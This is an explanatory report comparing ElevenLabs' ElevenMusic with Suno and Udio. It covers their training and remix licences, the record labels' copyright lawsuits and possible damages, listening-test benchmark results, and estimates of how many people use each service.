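ElevenLabs also needed permission from the owners of the music it copied to train its models. At the April 2026 launch, Derek Cournoyer said that ElevenMusic ran on a "fully licensed music model". Suno and Udio had started without licences, and the three major labels sued both in June 2024.

### Training licences and remix licences

To train a music model, a developer copies recordings, usually whole ones, so that software can find patterns in them. A training licence permits the developer to make and use those copies. It normally has to cover two copyrights, because a label usually controls the recording and a publisher usually controls the composition.

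The Swedish collecting society STIM offers a fairly simple licence that lets an AI company copy recordings and the compositions behind them to train one version of a model. Training another version requires another licence. STIM's members choose whether to take part.

Remixing a known song requires a different kind of licence. If a fan wants a techno version of a famous ballad, the service needs permission to alter that recording and composition, and to let other people hear the result. If the new version imitates the singer, the service will normally need the singer's agreement as well. Universal's 2025 deal with Udio is this kind of licence. *AI Music With Major-Label Support* describes a paid platform where fans generate music from recordings by artists on Universal's labels.

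A company with a licence to train its model on songs still needs a separate licence to let users remix them. ElevenMusic users can therefore remix tracks by other users or from the company's own album, but not songs from its licensing partners' catalogues.

### The Merlin and Kobalt agreements

ElevenLabs announced agreements with Merlin and Kobalt on 5 August 2025, the day it released Eleven Music. Merlin negotiates digital licences for independent labels and distributors, which together hold about 15% of the recorded music market, so it could supply recordings. Kobalt, a music publisher with more than a million songs, could supply the compositions.

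Merlin and Kobalt licensed only part of their catalogues. Billboard reported that artists and songwriters had to opt in, and that a song qualified only if Merlin's members controlled all of the recording and Kobalt controlled all of the composition. A song by two writers would not qualify if one of them had a different publisher. A Kobalt writer's song released by Universal, Sony or Warner would not qualify either, because those labels are not Merlin members. Kobalt says it represents over 35% of the top 100 songs and albums in the US and UK, but the rule probably excluded most of them.

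Kobalt's agreement lasts two years and applies worldwide. Its songwriters share a royalty pool according to how many of their works ElevenLabs uses for training, with more weight for songs that are popular on other platforms. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

payment = P × (n × w) / T

Here P is the pool, n is the number of a songwriter's works in the training set, w is the popularity weight of those works, and T is the total of n × w for everyone in the pool. Suppose the pool holds $100,000 and the training set has 10,000 songs, each with a weight of 1. A songwriter with 20 of the songs would receive $200. If those 20 songs had a weight of 2, the payment would be about $399. Under this formula, a songwriter does not earn more when users generate a lot of music in their style.

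Publishers did unusually well from the deal. Streaming services pay about a quarter of their royalties to the publishing side and the rest to the recording side, but under this deal each side gets about half, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Kobalt’s AI deal with Suno rival ElevenLabs guarantees publishing ‘parity’*. A publishing source defended the split, saying publishers bring the lyrics and "the building blocks of the composition", while labels bring the recording. Kobalt also obtained a "most favoured nation" clause, which automatically raises its terms if a label negotiates better ones. Music Business Worldwide suggested this might put off large labels that expect more than half.

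The agreement also restricts what the model may produce. Kobalt told its songwriters that generated songs would contain no names, titles or lyrics from existing works and "no identifiable soundalikes". An outside company chosen jointly by Kobalt and ElevenLabs checks the output for copyrighted material and blocks any it finds. Kobalt also listed watermarking as a safeguard, but ElevenLabs' terms don't guarantee a watermark on every song.

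In an email to its songwriters, Kobalt described a narrower product than ElevenMusic. This "production music library" would make custom audio for studios, brands and creators, and Kobalt listed background music, novelty songs and social media clips as uses. It assured writers that the model was not meant to replace the traditional uses of their work. Eight months later, ElevenLabs opened an app with charts, artist pages and mood stations, where generated songs compete for listeners much as ordinary songs do on Spotify. The contract may well allow this, but a songwriter who opted in because of the email might not have expected it.

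Neither company has given the size of the pool or the number of songs whose owners opted in. Less is known about Merlin's terms than Kobalt's, although a source told Billboard that the safeguards and payments were similar. It is unclear what happens to a trained model when the two years end, around August 2027. ElevenLabs cannot simply delete one songwriter's influence from a finished model, so the contract would have to let it keep using the model or require it to train another.

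### The Believe agreement

Believe's agreement with ElevenLabs came on 30 April 2026, the day after the full ElevenMusic platform opened. Believe distributes recordings for independent artists and labels, so the agreement could add recordings that Merlin's members do not control.

The terms are even less clear than Merlin's. Music Business Worldwide reported the agreement without saying which artists' music it covered, whether they had to opt in or what they would earn. The agreement came too late to supply music for the model ElevenMusic used at launch.

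### Testing the claim of a fully licensed model

The Merlin and Kobalt deals have the same timing problem. ElevenLabs said their artists and songwriters would help develop Eleven Music Pro, a later model it expected to release within months. Music Business Worldwide understood that the basic version had been trained on production music, which is written for films, advertisements and broadcasts. ElevenMusic launched in April on that basic model, now called Music v1. The two best-known licences in the launch coverage may therefore have had nothing to do with the songs people were making.

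Music Business Worldwide reported that ElevenLabs had also signed a deal with SourceAudio, a licensing platform, for access to millions of songs already cleared for AI training. The company had an agreement with Landr, a music production and distribution company, as well. Staniszewski mentioned "a number of other partners" that ElevenLabs had not named in its announcement.

The claim that v1 is fully licensed could be true even if no Merlin or Kobalt song went into it, because the model could have been trained only on properly licensed production music. Some indirect evidence supports the claim. Merlin, Kobalt, Believe and later Universal all agreed to work with ElevenLabs, and each had good reason to ask where ElevenLabs got its training music. No major label appears to have sued the company over its music models.

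However, outsiders cannot check the claim, because ElevenLabs has not published a list of the catalogues it used or an independent audit of them. It's also unclear whether Music v2 or v2.5 is the promised Pro model under another name. If one of them is, Merlin and Kobalt songs may have entered ElevenMusic in May or September; otherwise, they may not have been added yet.

European law may eventually force more disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency*. But a model that only makes music may not count as general-purpose.

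Some critics care more about who benefits from a licence than about whether the developer had one. In June 2026, the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal over money from their AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). The suit doesn't involve ElevenLabs, but the problem could arise with any licence, because a label or music library may own a recording outright and license it without asking the people who played on it.

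Kobalt and Merlin reply that their agreements were voluntary. Kobalt's chief executive, Laurent Hubert, told clients that the deal offered "true choice", and Merlin's Jeremy Sirota said its consents, compensation and guardrails ensured respect for artists' work. That is a reasonable answer for the people those two companies represent, but it does not cover the musicians behind the production music in the first model, whose terms ElevenLabs has not described.

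### The 2024 lawsuits and the fair-use defence

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Boston and Udio in New York. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the US labels' trade body, coordinated the suits on their behalf. According to Hueston Hennigan's *Record Labels Sue Generative AI Companies for Copyright Infringement*, a notice from the labels' lawyers, these were the first suits by record labels over AI companies' use of their recordings.

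Suno filed its answer on 1 August 2024, according to AI Law Wiki's *UMG Recordings Inc v Suno Inc*. Suno did not deny using the labels' music. It said it had trained its model on tens of millions of recordings, presumably including theirs, and that this was fair use.

Fair use is a US legal rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took and the effect on the original's market. Suno relies heavily on purpose. It says any copying took place in a "back-end process" that the public never sees, and that the aim was to make a new product. The amount taken seems less helpful to Suno, because training generally uses whole recordings.

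The outcome of the argument about the market is harder to predict. A generated song can compete with a recording without resembling it, and the labels argue that large numbers of such songs dilute the market for theirs. They cite a Deezer report that AI tracks made up more than half of daily uploads in July 2026. But uploads measure supply, and songs that nobody plays would cost the labels very little. Suno can also argue that copyright has never protected musicians against new songs in the same style. The labels would answer that a human songwriter does not need to copy millions of recordings to write a song.

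Suno's recent licences could complicate its defence. The labels can cite them as proof that AI companies will pay for training music, and argue that unlicensed training deprived the labels of that income. Suno might reply that this is circular, since nobody owes a fee for a use the law already allows.

### The stream-ripping claim

The labels have since added a claim that Suno took many recordings from YouTube by stream-ripping, which means saving a file from a service that only offers it for streaming. YouTube uses a "rolling cipher", a changing code that makes its files harder to download, and US law prohibits bypassing some kinds of technical protection.

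In its answer of 1 September 2026, Suno acknowledged that it had used YT-DLP, a free downloading program, to obtain audio from YouTube for training. It denies breaking the law and argues that the labels lack standing, the legal right to sue over the claim. It also disputes that the cipher is the kind of protection the law covers.

Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) suggests that the claim may make the fair-use defence easier to defeat. A judge might view copying less favourably if it began with a prohibited download. The labels could also win damages for the downloading, even if the court found the training fair.

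### The settlements with Universal and Warner

Universal was the first to settle, reaching an agreement with Udio in October 2025. Warner followed on 19 November with a deal covering its recordings and publishing business, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG settles Udio lawsuit, strikes licensing deal for ‘next-generation’ AI music platform*.

Warner settled with Suno later the same month. Suno promised to release more advanced, licensed models in 2026 and to retire the existing ones. It gave up considerably less than Udio did, since it could keep its open-ended generator and its users could still take their songs elsewhere, subject to later download caps.

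By the end of 2025, Warner was working with both Suno and Udio, and Universal was Udio's partner. Universal is still suing Suno, and Sony has settled with neither company.

### Suno v6 and the retirement of the older models

Suno released its v6 models on 9 September 2026 and said it had developed them with Warner, BMG and Believe. It retired its older models at the same time, as it had agreed with Warner. Brody said the new training data "doesn't include data from Universal or Sony", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026).

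Brody may have meant only that Universal and Sony supplied no recordings. Different companies often own a recording and its composition, so a Warner recording could contain a song that Universal or Sony publishes. Suno would need separate permission from the publisher to use that song, and it has not explained how it dealt with such songs.

Suno has also disclosed little about the music it did use. It named its partners but did not say which catalogues it used or how much music they contained. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, calls this "a significant gap" for a launch that depended on the difference between licensed and disputed models. The same criticism applies to ElevenLabs.

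Believe may have contributed little to the first version of v6. Its partnership with Suno became public only the day before the launch. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reported that music from participating Believe and TuneCore artists was "now being added", along with music from BMG, which suggests at least some of this music arrived late.

Brody says the deals are meant to build new products with artists and rights holders, and that people who see them as a way to acquire data misunderstand them. But anyone who wants to know whether v6 is a licensed model still has to ask about the data.

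### The dispute over v6

Universal and Sony sued Suno again on 18 September, nine days after the launch. They allege that v6 learned from people's use of the older models, which had learned from copied recordings. The labels call v6 the "fruit of the poisonous tree" and say that Suno is laundering the earlier infringement, according to the Taiwanese news report *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」* (葉, 2026).

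Suno says it trained v6 on licensed music from partners, its own team's research and signals from its community, which record which of two versions of a song a user preferred. It says it did not use audio that people had uploaded. Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026) reports Suno's reply slightly differently, with users' creations included in the training material.

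A listener's preference between two songs is of little use for training unless the developer also knows something about the songs. One common method is to train a separate program to predict which song listeners will like, and that program has to analyse both. Suno's older models made the songs, so if Suno used this method, some influence from the disputed recordings could have reached v6 without Suno copying any of them again.

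Such influence might not infringe copyright, which normally protects recordings and compositions, not general knowledge such as listeners' preference for a louder chorus. The labels would have a stronger case if Suno had trained v6 directly on the old models' songs. Suno's training records should show whether it did, and the labels have already gained access to earlier records through the 2024 case.

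### What Suno could owe

The labels' September complaint lists 60,202 recordings, while their 2024 complaint listed 560. According to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), the labels say they chose the 560 as examples because Suno would not reveal what it had trained on. They identified the others after Suno had to give them access to its training data.

The labels first tried to add 61,026 recordings to the 2024 case. On 18 August, Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused to add them but allowed the stream-ripping claim. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*, he wanted to decide the fair-use question without more delay and suggested that the labels file a separate suit.

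US law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes. The maximums are therefore:

2024 case: 560 × $150,000 = $84 million

September 2026 case: 60,202 × $150,000 = $9.03 billion

The labels also want up to $2,500 for each time Suno bypassed YouTube's protection. Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June, so the maximum in the new case is well over the value of the company. Courts can award far less, as the usual minimum of $750 a work would come to about $45 million. If Suno wins on fair use, it will owe nothing for the training. The large figure mainly strengthens the labels' position in any settlement talks.

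### Cases still open in December 2026

No US court has ruled on whether Suno's or Udio's training was fair use, though Tech Times in June expected a decision during the summer. In the 2024 case against Suno, the two sides have until 22 June 2027 to file the motions that could settle the question without a trial. On 30 October, Suno asked Judge Saylor to pause the labels' newer case until he decides those motions, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

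Sony is Udio's remaining opponent. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* reports that on 29 June a New York judge refused to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to its 2024 case, leaving it at 333 works. Sony then filed another suit over thousands of recordings, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*.

On 31 July, the Munich Regional Court ruled against Suno and in favour of GEMA, which represents German songwriters and publishers. *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) notes that Suno disagrees with the judgment and may appeal. The judgment does not decide the American cases, because Germany has no general fair-use rule. EU law permits some copying for data analysis, but copyright owners can opt out.

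| Case | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Universal and Sony against Suno, 2024 | Motions that could decide the case due by 22 June 2027 |
| Universal and Sony against Suno, September 2026 | Suno asked for a pause on 30 October |
| Sony against Udio, 2024 | No fair-use ruling |
| Sony against Udio, July 2026 | No ruling reported |
| GEMA against Suno, Germany | GEMA won on 31 July; Suno may appeal |
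| Koda against Suno, Denmark | Koda sued in November 2025 |
| SOCAN against Suno, Canada | SOCAN sued on 2 September 2026 |
| Round Hill Music against Suno and Bright Data | Round Hill sued on 17 August 2026 |
| Jason Isbell and three other artists against Suno | Proposed class action, begun on 1 September 2026 |

Koda and SOCAN, like GEMA, collect royalties for songwriters. Round Hill, a music publisher, says its damages could reach $1 billion or more and that it does not intend to settle. Its lawsuit also names Bright Data, which collects data from websites. Isbell's case is about names and likenesses, so a licence for recordings would not resolve it.

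Complete Music Update sees a contradiction between Suno's friendly licensing announcements and its attacks on the music industry in court. In its October answer, Suno accused the labels of trying to extend a monopoly over music. The two approaches can still work together, because a chance of winning on fair use can help a company negotiate cheaper licences, and having those licences can let it keep operating if it loses.

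### ElevenLabs' agreement with Universal

On 10 September, the day after Suno released v6, ElevenLabs and Universal announced a multi-year agreement, ElevenLabs' first with a major label. They plan a new platform where fans can make remixes, mashups and other versions of songs by participating artists. It may offer "personalized vocal experiences", which the companies have not explained. They will also develop AI tools for artists and songwriters.

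The new platform will be separate from ElevenMusic and from the service that gives developers access to ElevenLabs' music models. Music v2.5 came out the next day as an update to the existing products. The agreement is therefore not evidence that v2.5 was trained on Universal's recordings, and it gives ElevenMusic subscribers no reason to expect Universal's songs in the app.

The platform had no name or release date as of September, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026). It does not appear to have launched by December. Universal has also signed AI agreements with Udio, Spotify, Nvidia and the music company Klay, so fans will probably be able to remix Universal's artists on other platforms too.

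The deal may also test Kobalt's "most favoured nation" clause. If Universal obtained more than half of the royalties, Kobalt could ask for the same improvement. ElevenLabs might argue that the clause applies only to Eleven Music, since the new platform is a different product. Neither Universal nor ElevenLabs has published the financial terms.

### Udio's licensed platform

Udio has signed most of the partners it needs. Kobalt signed a licensing deal with Udio on 9 April 2026, following Universal, Warner and Merlin, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal, Warner, and Merlin deals, now Udio inks licensing agreement*. Udio plans to train its new platform on authorised music, so it will need training licences as well as permission for fans to change individual songs.

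Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, showed the company's upcoming app to Kobalt's members at a private webinar on 30 April. Water & Music's *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck* reports that Udio will call it Starstruck and design it for phones and ordinary fans. Artists and songwriters will choose whether to take part, and rights holders will earn royalties each time a fan makes something. ElevenMusic instead pays artists according to plays.

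Interspace Music's *Udio Details Upcoming AI Music Service, Starstruck* describes the four modes that Starstruck will have. Cover reinterprets a song in a new style, Reimagine keeps the lyrics but changes the music, and Remix changes the genre or style of an existing recording. Create combines a fan's own lyrics with an artist's voice, within limits on content. Each mode uses different rights. Reimagine needs rights to the lyrics but perhaps not to the original recording, while Create depends mainly on permission to use the voice.

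Udio planned to launch Starstruck later in 2026, but there was no sign of a release by early December. Its existing generator is still available inside what Universal Music Group calls a "walled garden", with filtering and fingerprinting to catch copyrighted material. In July, Udio added software to protect its streams from copying, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). Udio has some of the best licences for a future service, but people are still using a model built without them. Its latest numbered model dates from July 2024, before any of these agreements.

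### How much of ElevenLabs' advantage remains

ElevenLabs' licensing advantage was smaller in April than the launch coverage suggested. Udio already had agreements with Merlin and Kobalt, as well as two major labels. But ElevenLabs could say that its licences covered a working song generator, while Udio was still developing its licensed app and Suno was using v5.5, which it later retired.

| Service | Licences in April 2026 | Licences in December 2026 |
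|---|---|---|
| ElevenMusic | Production music, with Merlin and Kobalt signed for a later model and Believe added on 30 April | The same partners; Universal only for a separate platform |
| Suno | Warner signed, but no licensed model released | Warner, BMG and Believe for v6 |
| Udio | Universal, Warner, Merlin and Kobalt for a future platform | The same partners; no reported launch |

Suno has closed much of that gap. Its current models also use licensed music, and its main product has one major label as a partner, while ElevenMusic has none. ElevenLabs does have an agreement with Universal, another major label, but so far it has added nothing to the app.

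Believe's change of position removed another advantage. In April, Believe blocked songs made with Suno from its distribution services. Under the September partnership, such songs can become eligible for release through Believe and TuneCore, Constantin reports. Suno has not said whether this includes songs made with the retired models.

ElevenLabs still faces clearly less legal risk than Suno. It has made no admission like Suno's about YouTube, and the labels are not seeking billions of dollars from it. Suno's subscribers share some of Suno's risk, because a judgment against v6 could force the company to change or withdraw the model. They would still have the songs they had already downloaded, but they might be unable to make new ones in the same style.

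## Song quality and number of users

Researchers compare AI-generated songs mainly by playing people two songs and asking which is better, or by using software that predicts how people would rate each song. In a large listening test, ElevenLabs' music models, including v2.5, ranked well below Suno's. The main recent tests of both kinds don't include Udio.

### How listening tests produce a score

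In a paired test, a listener hears two songs made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and chooses one. Most people find this easier than rating a song out of ten. *Music Arena* (2025), a paper about a public voting site for music models, describes how to turn these choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry method, which finds the scores that best explain all the votes. The method can compare two models that were never paired, as long as both were paired with some of the same other models.

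Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, puts its results on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. On a standard Elo scale, the chance that a listener prefers model A to model B is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two models' scores. Models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* explains the company's rules. The public can vote on its site, but only votes from listeners it has vetted affect the scores. Listeners must hear at least 10 seconds of each song before choosing. The company sets all songs to about the same volume because listeners might otherwise favor a song for being louder. Songs last about three minutes where the model allows it, and in the vocal test the model must write the lyrics and sing them.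 The company accepts no payment for listing a model or for a good result.

### ElevenLabs' and Suno's models in blind tests

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1* ranks 13 models that make songs with vocals. The scores below come from the version released after its statistical method changed in October 2026. The last column is calculated from each model's score using the Elo formula.

| Model | Rank | Score | Samples | Estimated wins against Eleven Music v2.5 |
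|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1 | 1144 | 3,037 | 68% |
| Suno v6-mini | 2 | 1132 | 3,151 | 66% |
| Mureka V9.5 | 3 | 1102 | 3,107 | 62% |
| Google Lyria 3.5 | 5 | 1051 | 3,164 | 55% |
| Eleven Music v2.5 | 7 | 1016 | 3,220 | n/a |
| Eleven Music v2 | 8 | 1002 | 3,259 | 48% |
| Eleven Music (the first model) | 10 | 999 | 3,214 | 48% |

Listeners would choose Suno v6 over ElevenLabs' best model, Eleven Music v2.5, about two times in three. Their scores are 128 points apart, and each has a margin of error of 18 points either way. Someone who tries both services with a single prompt could still easily conclude that ElevenLabs' model is better, since it would win about a third of the comparisons.

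Suno's free model, v6-mini, scored almost as well as the full v6. Free Suno users therefore get a model that listeners prefer to ElevenMusic's default.

ElevenLabs has made less progress between versions than its announcements suggest, at least for songs with vocals. Mulliner called v2.5 "a step up in quality across genres", but it scored 14 points more than v2 and 17 more than the original model, and both differences are within the margins of error. Even if the 14-point gain is real, listeners would choose v2.5 over v2 only about 52% of the time.

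The improvement is clearer in music without vocals. An older ranking from September, Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, gave Eleven Music v2 a score of 1050 from 2,170 samples and the first model 1002 from 697, with margins of error that do not overlap. Suno v5.5 scored 1171, so it would be expected to win about 67% of comparisons with v2 and 73% with the first model. The comparison with the first model is the closest available guide to the April launch, when ElevenMusic used that model and Suno used v5.5. The September ranking did not include v2.5 or v6.

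Scores from the two rankings are not comparable, because each ranking has a different reference model at 1000. ElevenLabs' scores of 1050 for instrumentals and 1016 for vocals therefore do not show that it is better at instrumentals. The voters may differ too, since Artificial Analysis described the September ranking as based on users' votes and the newer one as based on votes from its own evaluators.

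The test also leaves out much of what people do in the apps. Artificial Analysis generates one track per prompt, while Suno users can keep the better of two versions and ElevenMusic users can regenerate a weak chorus. A patient user could probably get better songs from either service than the ones in the test. Voters may choose after 10 seconds, which gives models whose songs open strongly an advantage over models whose songs are best in the chorus.

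### WildSongBench

Automated scoring is cheaper than paying listeners. Developers usually train a model on songs that people have rated, then use it to predict the ratings of new songs. The model can score thousands of songs and gives the same song the same score every time, but it can only detect the kinds of quality found in its training examples.

WildSongBench, which the YuE2 team published in September 2026, relies mainly on scores of this kind. Its 192 prompts, 94 in Chinese and 98 in English, are based on real users' requests and cover 15 groups of genres. The team tested 17 settings: seven from commercial services, eight from other publicly released systems and two from YuE2 itself. It did not test any ElevenLabs or Udio model, so WildSongBench cannot rank ElevenMusic against Suno and Udio.

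The main quality score comes from *SongBench* (2026), an automated system that rates seven aspects of a song, including its melody, structure, mixing and vocals. Of Suno's models, v5, which Suno retired in September, had the highest average at 6.8721, followed by v5.5 at 6.7150, v6 at 6.5562 and v6-wild at 6.4195. On these figures, Suno's models got worse over the year.

Human listeners disagreed with the SongBench scores. The YuE2 team also asked experts to compare songs without knowing which system had made them. The panel included 62 paid listeners who had trained at a conservatory or worked in audio AI research. The table shows how three Suno models did against YuE2's best setting, which averaged 6.9632 on SongBench.

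| Suno model | SongBench average | Judgments favouring Suno | Judgments favouring YuE2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4.5 | 6.6995 | 30.5% | 57.3% |
| v5 | 6.8721 | 39.9% | 40.4% |
| v6 | 6.5562 | 59.3% | 31.6% |

Of the three, v6 had the lowest SongBench score, but it was the only one that the experts clearly preferred to YuE2. They did not compare v6 directly with v5, but they would probably have preferred v6, because it easily beat YuE2 while v5 only matched it.

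Artificial Analysis' listeners also disagreed with SongBench, which placed Mureka V9, another commercial song generator, well above Suno v6, at 6.9377. They gave Suno v6 an 81-point lead over Mureka V9, enough to win about 61% of comparisons. Because two separate groups of listeners contradicted the software, v6's low SongBench score is weak evidence that it is a worse model than v5.

The songs used to build SongBench may explain the mismatch. Of the 20,000 songs its developers collected, 12,000 came from Suno v4, v4.5 and v5, 7,000 came from open systems, and only 1,000 were professional recordings by people. Suno trained v6 from scratch on different data, so its songs may differ from the older ones in ways that lower their scores but that listeners enjoy. The YuE2 paper doesn't test this explanation.

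The team behind WildSongBench also had an interest in the result, because it built YuE2, one of the competitors. The higher of YuE2's two scores needs particular care because the team selected the songs differently. For most systems, it generated two songs per prompt and kept the one with the more accurate lyrics. For YuE2's best setting, it generated eight and chose mainly by SongBench's own musicality score. Selecting songs by the same measure used to grade them is bound to raise the grade. With the standard two songs, YuE2 scored 6.7316, behind Suno v5 and Mureka 9.

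The team deserves some credit for openness. It published the prompts and scoring code, treated expert listening as its main evidence, and reported the heavy defeat by Suno v6. ElevenLabs or Udio could run the same prompts through their own models and publish the scores.

WildSongBench also measures how well a song follows its prompt, on a scale from 0 to 5. Suno v6 scored 4.63 and v5 scored 4.59. This fits Suno's claim, reported by Axios, that v6 is better at following detailed instructions, though the difference is small.

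### Written reviews

Most written reviews of these services add little to the listening tests, because the reviewers don't say which prompts they used or how they chose the songs. For example, *Download ElevenMusic (free) for iOS and Web App* (Roques, 2026) recommends Udio to people who care most about sound quality and creative control, but does not describe a listening test. The AI Musicpreneur's review of ElevenMusic is more detailed, but the newsletter is a partner of ElevenLabs.

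For *Suno Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, Tools.us.org sorted 100 App Store reviews from late October and early November by looking for set keywords. Enjoyment of the app and recommendations to others came up in 31 reviews, and ease of use in four. Eight contained complaints about subscription prices or subscriber-only features, and three contained complaints about bugs.

The site also gives Suno 9.7 out of 10, which is the average of the app's ratings on the App Store (4.9 stars) and Google Play (4.8), doubled. The rating shows that people who use Suno tend to like it, but few of them will have made the same song on ElevenMusic and compared the two.

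### How many people use ElevenMusic and Suno

Suno is far larger than ElevenMusic on every measure available for both. ElevenLabs does not appear to have published user or subscriber numbers for ElevenMusic, so the best figures are outside estimates from the app's first few months. Udio does not appear to have released recent figures either.

| Measure | ElevenMusic | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| App Store ratings | 31, averaging 4.33 (about June 2026) | 389,949 in the US, averaging 4.9 (6 November 2026) |
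| Google Play ratings | No Android app | 2,631,306, averaging 4.8 (5 November 2026) |
| Downloads | About 1,600 on iOS (estimate, about June) | More than 10 million on Android (2025) |
| People using the service | 469 a month on iOS (estimate, about June) | More than 100 million in total since launch (June) |
| Paying subscribers | Not published | About 2 million (June) |
| Revenue | Under $10,000 a month on iOS (estimate, about June) | About $150 million in 2025 |

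The ElevenMusic estimates come from AppGoblin's *ElevenMusic by ElevenLabs*, a profile on an app-analytics site. Apple does not publish download numbers, so sites like this estimate them from public signals such as ratings and chart positions. Because ElevenMusic had only 31 ratings, the estimates could be badly wrong. The average rating is also unstable, since one more one-star rating would have lowered it from 4.33 to about 4.2.

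The estimates also cover only the iOS app. At $9.99 a month, revenue of less than $10,000 means at most about 1,000 subscribers, not counting anyone who subscribed on the website. The number of users was growing quickly from a small base, with more than half of the 31 ratings arriving in a single week.

Suno was also growing, from a much larger base. Its number of App Store ratings more than doubled in about six months, reaching 158,000 by May. In one week of early November, Suno gained 5,883 ratings, about 190 times ElevenMusic's entire total in June.

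Suno's user and subscriber figures come from the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Suno raises at a $5.4bn valuation*, reported them when Suno raised money in June and had good reason to choose flattering numbers. The revenue and subscriber figures are at least consistent with each other. Revenue of $150 million in a year is $12.5 million a month, which would take 1.25 million subscribers paying $10 each. Two million subscribers by the following June is plausible for a company growing that fast.

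A more recent revenue figure has weaker support. *AI音乐“寄生虫”Suno估值54亿美元 却遭唱片巨头90亿索赔* (2026), a short report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports without giving a source that in late November Suno was on course for $300 million in annual revenue. With two million subscribers, that would average $12.50 a month each, which is possible if enough of them pay for Premier.

A data breach at Suno provided an outside check on its number of users. Varvaris (2026), in *Suno Confirms Breach That Reportedly Impacted 55.3 Million Users*, reported in July that the leaked data contained more than 55 million unique email addresses. That is well below Suno's figure of 100 million, but both could be right, because the leak may not have included every account and Suno may count people who tried it without giving an email address. The leaked purchase records were clearly incomplete, since there were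 only tens of thousands of them, far fewer than Suno's subscribers.

### Why the counts are not interchangeable

The user figures for Suno (100 million) and ElevenMusic (469) are counted differently. Suno counts everyone who has ever used it, including people who made one song and never returned. AppGoblin estimates how many people open the ElevenMusic app in a month. Suno's monthly users must be fewer than 100 million, perhaps far fewer. Suno's lead is certainly large, but dividing one figure by the other would greatly exaggerate it.

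Estimates of downloads based on ratings span too wide a range to be useful. In 2025, Suno's Google Play listing showed 447,000 reviews and "10M+" downloads, a label Google uses for anything from 10 million to just under 50 million. Suno therefore had between 22 and 112 downloads per review. Applying those ratios to the 2.6 million reviews in November would give between 59 million and 294 million downloads. The proportion of people who leave a review can also change, for instance if an app starts asking for one after every good song.

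Song totals are even harder to convert into user numbers. Roques reports, without giving a source, that people make more than a million songs a month on ElevenMusic. A million songs could come from 2,500 Pro subscribers who each used their full allowance of 400 under the December limits, or from 100,000 people who made ten each.

The figure suggests that AppGoblin's estimate misses most of the service's use. If all 469 monthly users had been Pro subscribers who used up their allowance, they would have made fewer than 190,000 songs. Either ElevenMusic grew severalfold between June and October, or most people make songs on the website, or the estimate was too low.

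ElevenLabs' other well-known total, reported by Music Business Worldwide, is the nearly 14 million songs that people made with the Eleven Music model between August 2025 and March 2026. That is just under two million a month, nearly twice the rate reported for the ElevenMusic app in October. The March total covers everyone who used the model, while the October figure covers only the app and leaves out songs made in ElevenCreative, so the difference does not show that ElevenLabs' music business has shrunk by half.

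Song totals also include the extra versions that both services make from one request, and users reject many of these without playing them to the end.

Revenue is a better guide to a business's strength, but ElevenLabs does not report its music revenue separately. The company's annual recurring revenue of more than $330 million is over twice what Suno earned in 2025, but most of it comes from products unrelated to songs. The comparison shows only that ElevenLabs can afford to support a small music app for some time.

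### Android and other devices

ElevenMusic has no Android app. ElevenLabs lists only an iOS app and the website, and White directs people to the same two in the guide updated on 30 November. Android users can open the website on their phones, where it adjusts to the small screen. Udio also has only an iOS app and a website, while Suno has apps for both iOS and Android.

The lack of an Android app could deprive ElevenMusic of many potential users. In November, about 87% of Suno's combined App Store and Google Play ratings were on Google Play. That figure may overstate Android's share, because the App Store count covers only the United States and the Google Play count may be wider. Even so, a large part of Suno's audience uses Android. A website is enough for making an occasional song, but it's less convenient for everyday listening, which ElevenLabs also wants people to use ElevenMusic for.

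ElevenMusic launched on more Apple devices than Suno supported. According to ElevenLabs' App Store listing, it ran on iPhones, iPads, newer Macs and the Vision Pro headset. Suno's app was designed only for the iPhone, though it also ran on newer Macs. But Suno's app was available in ten languages, compared with five for ElevenMusic, including several that ElevenMusic lacked, such as Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Korean.

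### Google and other competitors

ElevenMusic also competes with companies other than Suno and Udio. Google may be the most important, because it has put song-making inside Gemini, its general AI assistant. According to Google's Android site, people can turn a musical idea into a track in the Gemini app, and each track carries a digital watermark that does not change the sound. Someone who already has Gemini can try this without installing or signing up for a music app.

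Google's music models have also done better than ElevenLabs' in listening tests. Lyria 3.5 scored 35 points higher than Eleven Music v2.5 for songs with vocals and, in September, 35 points higher than Eleven Music v2 for instrumentals. These leads are modest, but they mean ElevenLabs cannot count on better sound to draw people away from an assistant they already use. It has to rely more on its editing tools and community, which a general assistant may not match.

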